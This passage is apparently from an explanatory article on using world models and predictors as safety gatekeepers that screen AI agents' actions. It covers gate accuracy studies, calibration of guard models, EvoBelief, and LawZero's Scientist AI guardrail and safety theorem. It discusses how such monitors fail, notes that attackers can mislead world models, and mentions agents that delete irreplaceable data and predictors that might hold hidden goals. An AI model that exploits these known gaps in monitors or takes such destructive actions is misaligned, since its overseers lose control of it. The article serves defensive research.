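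The simplest use is a single-action gate, which accepts or rejects one proposal. Other systems rank several candidate actions by their predicted results and run only the best one. Some send rejected actions back to the agent with reasons and check the revised versions, repeating this until the model is confident enough. Ranking and revision can find better actions, but they also tend to select actions that the world model overrates, a problem known as the optimizer's curse.

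### How often the predictions are right

The survey's example of a single-action gate appears in *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. The agent carries out an action only when the world model predicts success. According to the survey, the gate made agents more successful at web tasks and prevented catastrophic actions.

To train the world models, the researchers recorded GPT-4o at work in simulated environments, with 40,000 runs in each of three text games and 70,000 in an online shop. They also used 160,000 public examples of calls to software tools. They then fine-tuned two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to predict the environment's next response. The table shows how often predictions matched the real response exactly:

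| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 64.7% | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld (science tasks) | 56.8% | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 17.7% | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 58.8% | 56.7% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench (software tools) | 0% | 0% | 48.9% |

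Exact match is a strict test, because a correct prediction in different words counts as wrong. The prompted models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. Even so, a small fine-tuned model beat every larger prompted model in all five environments. It was least accurate where the range of possible responses was widest.

High average accuracy doesn't show that a gate catches dangerous actions. If a model mispredicts 14 commands in 1,000, those 14 could include all the dangerous ones. The survey also reports a finding that a prediction can resemble the truth in wording and meaning yet omit the one detail that determines the decision. It cites a separate study of company software in which language models often failed to predict hidden side effects that spread from one part of a system to another. The nightly job's copying of deletions to the backup would be one such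 side effect.

*From Word to World* also tested longer sequences. Agents carried out whole tasks inside the fine-tuned Qwen model, and the researchers replayed the same actions in the real environment. In TextWorld, every GPT-4o-mini run succeeded inside the model, but only 69% succeeded on replay. With GPT-5 as the agent, every run succeeded both in the model and on replay. A world model can predict success reliably for one proposer and overestimate it for another, so engineers need to test a gate with the proposer it will screen.

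The paper's summary measure doesn't show this kind of error. It divides the agent's success rate on replay by its success rate when working directly in the real environment. For GPT-4-turbo in SciWorld this ratio is 0.99, which looks excellent. But the agent succeeded in 50% of runs inside the model and 37% on replay, so at least a quarter of the predicted successes were false, and that share matters more for a gatekeeper than the ratio.

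These errors are unintentional, but Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues (2026) found in *False Prophets* that attackers can also mislead text world models about what harmful actions will do.

### Getting a language model to express doubt

The most direct method is to ask the model for a probability of harm, or to read off the probability it gives to the word "harmful" as its answer. Guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or harmful, provide early evidence on how reliable such probabilities are. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, by Liu and others, tested nine of them and found that they tended to be overconfident and were particularly poorly calibrated on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Temperature scaling helped. Those models judged conversations, which is a different task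 from predicting what a command does to a server, so engineers would still have to check a stated risk of 3% against actual outcomes before comparing it with a limit of 5%.

Another method is to ask the model the same question many times, with some randomness in its answers, and count how often each result appears. One system in the survey estimates where household objects are by sampling GPT-3.5 repeatedly. The gatekeeper has to group answers by meaning before counting them, since "clears the cache" and "removes temporary files" may describe the same result.

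Like a small ensemble, repeated sampling can easily miss an unlikely danger. If the language model gives hypothesis C, the unset path variable, a probability of 0.02, the gatekeeper needs 149 samples for a 95% chance that at least one includes it. If the model has no information about the nightly job, no number of samples will include that job. Asking the model to list ways the command could go wrong, and then checking each one, takes less computation.

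Asking several different language models can reveal gaps that only some of them have. But models trained on much the same text can make the same mistake. *Wrong Together* found that disagreement between models is a weaker guide to errors in absolute levels than to errors in comparisons.

### Keeping a list of what is unproven

A gatekeeper can also record which of its beliefs it has tested. *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) builds such a record for agents that run on an unchanged language model. Each entry is a hypothesis that action A leads to result Y under condition C. For example, engineers could use a sandbox to test the hypothesis that "if the folder contains a link, this command also deletes the files the link points to."

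EvoBelief forms a hypothesis when an outcome contradicts a prediction, or when the agent doesn't know something that would change its decision. A new hypothesis can motivate an experiment but can't guide ordinary actions. Before an experiment, the system fixes which results would support the hypothesis and which would count against it. If the condition didn't hold or the result was unclear, the experiment counts as inconclusive and the hypothesis stays open.

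A hypothesis becomes a rule only after enough support from separate episodes, different objects and independent tests. The event that suggested it is never enough by itself. Later counterexamples narrow the rule to the cases that the remaining evidence supports, or remove its authority. These requirements guard against the common mistake of treating one surprising outcome as proof of a general law.

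The tests compared EvoBelief with a version in which no learned rule could affect predictions or plans. Learned rules raised the success rate on ALFWorld from 43% to 66% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 45% to 76% with GPT-5.4. On ScienceWorld, the rate rose from 47% to 64% and from 53% to 71%, respectively. EvoBelief's lead over the strongest rival was smaller when every agent also had a memory of past transitions. With GPT-5.4 on ScienceWorld, EvoBelief then had a success rate of 72%, compared with 68% for the rival. In a simulated reactor laboratory where agents had to discover quantitative laws, EvoBelief completed 83% of the ordinary tasks and 58% of the harder ones, while the other methods completed none.

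These figures measure finished tasks, and a gatekeeper would have to use the record differently. When no proven rule applies, EvoBelief falls back on the action it would have chosen from the language model's prediction. A gatekeeper that protects backups should instead treat the missing rule as a reason to check or refuse. EvoBelief also runs its experiments in the live environment, which is unacceptable when the experiment tests whether an action destroys something irreplaceable.

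### Agents that don't use a good world model

A language model with access to accurate predictions may still use them poorly. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, tested nine models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families that process both images and text. The models did four kinds of interactive task, such as crossing a frozen lake and pushing boxes in a puzzle, and answered four sets of questions about images.

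In the interactive tasks, the world model was an exact copy of the environment, where the agent could try an action without affecting the original. Any failure to benefit therefore came from how the agent used the copy. For the image questions, the world model was a video generator, which can make mistakes. The experiment compared agents that didn't know about the world model with agents that could choose to use it. The interactive tasks also included agents that had to simulate each action before taking it.

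Some agents used the world model in fewer than 1% of cases. Agents misused about 15% of the predictions, and giving them the world model or requiring them to use it lowered performance by up to 5%. In the interactive tasks, most models outside the GPT-5 family did worse on average when they had access to the world model. Within the GPT family, larger models used it less often than smaller ones. Llama models used it most, with little measurable benefit. The GPT models tested ranged from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5, so later agents may behave differently.

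A gatekeeper solves part of this problem by making the check compulsory. The results for compulsory simulation show that this isn't enough if the same agent chooses what to simulate and interprets the result. Qian and colleagues trace most of the declines to badly framed queries, ambiguous readings of the results and unstable use of them in later actions. They also found agents that simulated a single future and never examined alternatives.

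Predicting an action's outcome under only one hypothesis can make an agent more confident in a mistake. Suppose an agent asks, "What happens if I delete these temporary files?" The agent is already assuming hypothesis A, so the answer will probably be that the deletion is harmless, and the agent will become more confident without having learned anything. A gatekeeper should ask what the command would do under A, B and C separately. By comparing the three answers, it would find that its verdict depends on a link and a variable, both of which it can look up.

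### Classifying an action or predicting its consequences

Many gates for coding agents use a classifier that reads the command, and perhaps the conversation that led to it, and returns "allow" or "block" without predicting the result. This takes one step and can work well for familiar commands. It can fail because the same command can have different effects on different servers, as in the filter failures that Zhong and colleagues collected.

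A prediction gives engineers more to check than a classifier's decision does. If the model predicts that a command will delete 4,000 files and the command deletes 40,000, they have found an error even if nobody needed the files. A classifier that allowed the same command would appear to have been right. Engineers can therefore use predictions to gather evidence about the gatekeeper's accuracy long before a serious harm occurs.

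Predicting an action's effects before judging them adds another place for errors. The world model must predict that a call deletes a storage volume, and a judge must then recognise that the volume holds the only backups. If each is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right only about 90% of the time. A classifier trained on labelled harms skips the intermediate step, but its labels may not include the harm in question.

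Error rates for either kind of gate are easy to misread because dangerous commands are rare. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and a gate misses 10% of the dangerous commands and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the safe ones. Of 100,000 commands, it blocks 90 dangerous ones and about 500 safe ones, and lets 10 dangerous ones through. A reviewer who sees only the blocked commands will find about 85% of them harmless and may conclude that the gate is useless. The miss rate is also hard to measure. If a gate catches all 50 dangerous commands in a test, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 6% on its miss rate.

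### LawZero's distinction between claims and facts

Language models learn mainly from what people write, which includes mistakes, lies and wishful thinking. LawZero, the non-profit that Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025, wants to build a predictor called Scientist AI that treats such text as evidence to explain. Bengio said at the launch that the system would give probabilities instead of definite answers and would have "a sense of humility", according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*.

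*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the theory. Given some context, the predictor estimates the posterior probability that a statement is true. Before training, contextualization labels each item of data as either a factual observation or a communication act. Factual observations are direct measurements, results of computations and proven statements. Nearly everything else is recorded as a communication act, meaning that a certain source said something at a certain time.

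Suppose a note on the server reads "this folder holds temporary files only". The data would record as certain that an engineer wrote the note in 2023, but the note's claim would be a separate, unobserved statement. If the claim has a prior probability of 0.9, and such a note is twice as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the posterior is 0.9 × 2 / (0.9 × 2 + 0.1), or about 0.95. That leaves about a 5% chance that the note is wrong.

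The predictor can answer directly or use a second component, the Explainer, which proposes unobserved statements that might account for the evidence. The predictor assigns these statements probabilities and averages over them. For the cleanup command, a good Explainer would propose the unset variable and the link to the backup. Whenever the data contain a claim, the Explainer must also propose that the claim is true, which trains the predictor to estimate whether claims are true.

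### Training without a stake in the outcome

The training process must also satisfy consequence invariance, which means that it may not reward or select a predictor because of what happens after people act on its predictions. Suppose a predictor gives a high probability that a bank will fail, and customers who see the forecast withdraw their money, causing the bank to fail. Training that rewarded the predictor for being right in this way would favour predictors that make their own forecasts come true.

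Bengio and colleagues therefore train each predictor on a fixed dataset. The bank's failure may enter a later dataset as an ordinary observation, but nobody may use it to score the predictor that made the forecast or to choose between saved versions of that predictor. The predictor can still estimate the effects of publishing a forecast. Separate code determines what to do with that estimate, using criteria that people can inspect.

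That code includes a guardrail, which uses the predictor to estimate the probability p of harm from taking an action or releasing an answer. It compares the log-odds of harm, ln(p / (1 − p)), with the log-odds of harm if the system abstains. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the system withholds the answer and can switch to a safe fallback.

Because this rule compares acting with abstaining, it accounts for harm from refusal. In the earlier medical example, the drug had an 8% risk and leaving the infection untreated had a 20% risk. The log-odds are −2.44 with the drug and −1.39 without it, so the drug passes, although a fixed limit of 5% would block it. However, when risks are small, a change in log-odds reflects the relative change in risk. An action that raises a risk from one in a million to one in 100,000 adds 2.3 to the log-odds, while one that raises it from 20% to 40% adds only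 0.98. With a threshold of 1.5, the guardrail would block the first action and allow the second. A designer who wants to block both also needs an absolute limit.

### What the safety theorem covers

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, summarises the main result as an extremely small chance, under stated conditions, that training produces a dangerous system. The theorem itself gives a bound:

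probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Bengio and colleagues group the possible predictors by how well they score in training. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, before training has favoured any predictor. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million.

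The paper argues that both numbers are small, but does not measure them in a trained system. R_shell should be small because a difficult harmful plan needs many coordinated underestimates of risk. If a plan needs 20 false approvals, each with a probability of 0.1, the chance of getting all 20 is 10⁻²⁰ when they are independent, but 0.1 when a single shared error causes them all. The argument therefore depends on how correlated the errors are, and learned models can share errors, as seen in ensembles. C_bad should be small because training contains no signal that favours harm, although training could still favour harmful predictors because of some other feature they have.

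The argument covers harms that a single mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause unless the mistake is very large. But a single call deleted the PocketOS database. To prevent harms like that, the gatekeeper must predict accurately the first time, and the absence of a hidden plan gives little protection.

The theorem also measures danger by the posterior's probabilities. If the data contain no sign of the nightly job, the posterior may assign the cleanup a low risk, and a predictor that matches the posterior perfectly still counts as safe. Bengio and colleagues say they don't settle whether the data are enough to recognise the relevant hazards. They also exclude honest mistakes from a lack of data or computing power, deliberate misuse, manipulated questions, and agents that other people build on top of the predictor. The theory assumes that at least one of the causal models it can express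 is correct. They defend this assumption on the grounds that the models can use natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length.

### Objections and progress so far

One objection is that a capable predictor might develop goals of its own even though nobody rewards them. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a predictor would have to maintain a coordinated pattern of wrong risk estimates, which they expect to be rare at every level of training performance. Their reply depends on the arguments that R_shell and C_bad are small.

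Another objection is that a model might contain knowledge that its answers don't reveal. The Explainer reduces this problem by making the system state the hypotheses behind a prediction, and training penalises explanations whose probabilities are inconsistent. The paper acknowledges that some knowledge inside a network might not be expressible in words, so the problem remains partly open.

A more practical doubt is that the predictor may learn to recognise truth in physics and mathematics but fail to do so in subjects where nearly all the data are claims, such as office politics or undocumented servers. Bengio and colleagues answer that one fact often explains many separate claims, which should help the predictor generalise, but they present this as an assumption that experiments must check. For disputed moral statements, they promise only to record who said what, with no guarantee of finding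 the right answer.

By autumn 2026 LawZero was still building the system. The paper lists the requirements for contextualization but doesn't give a finished algorithm. It also rules out starting the predictor from an existing language model, so LawZero can't simply add a guardrail to a model that has already learned from ordinary text. Fine-tuning such a model could still provide evidence about whether the method improves safety and accuracy.

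BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the C$300 million will pay for more researchers and computing infrastructure. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* says researchers are still building the system. Bengio said at the launch that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, so the computing needs could be large.
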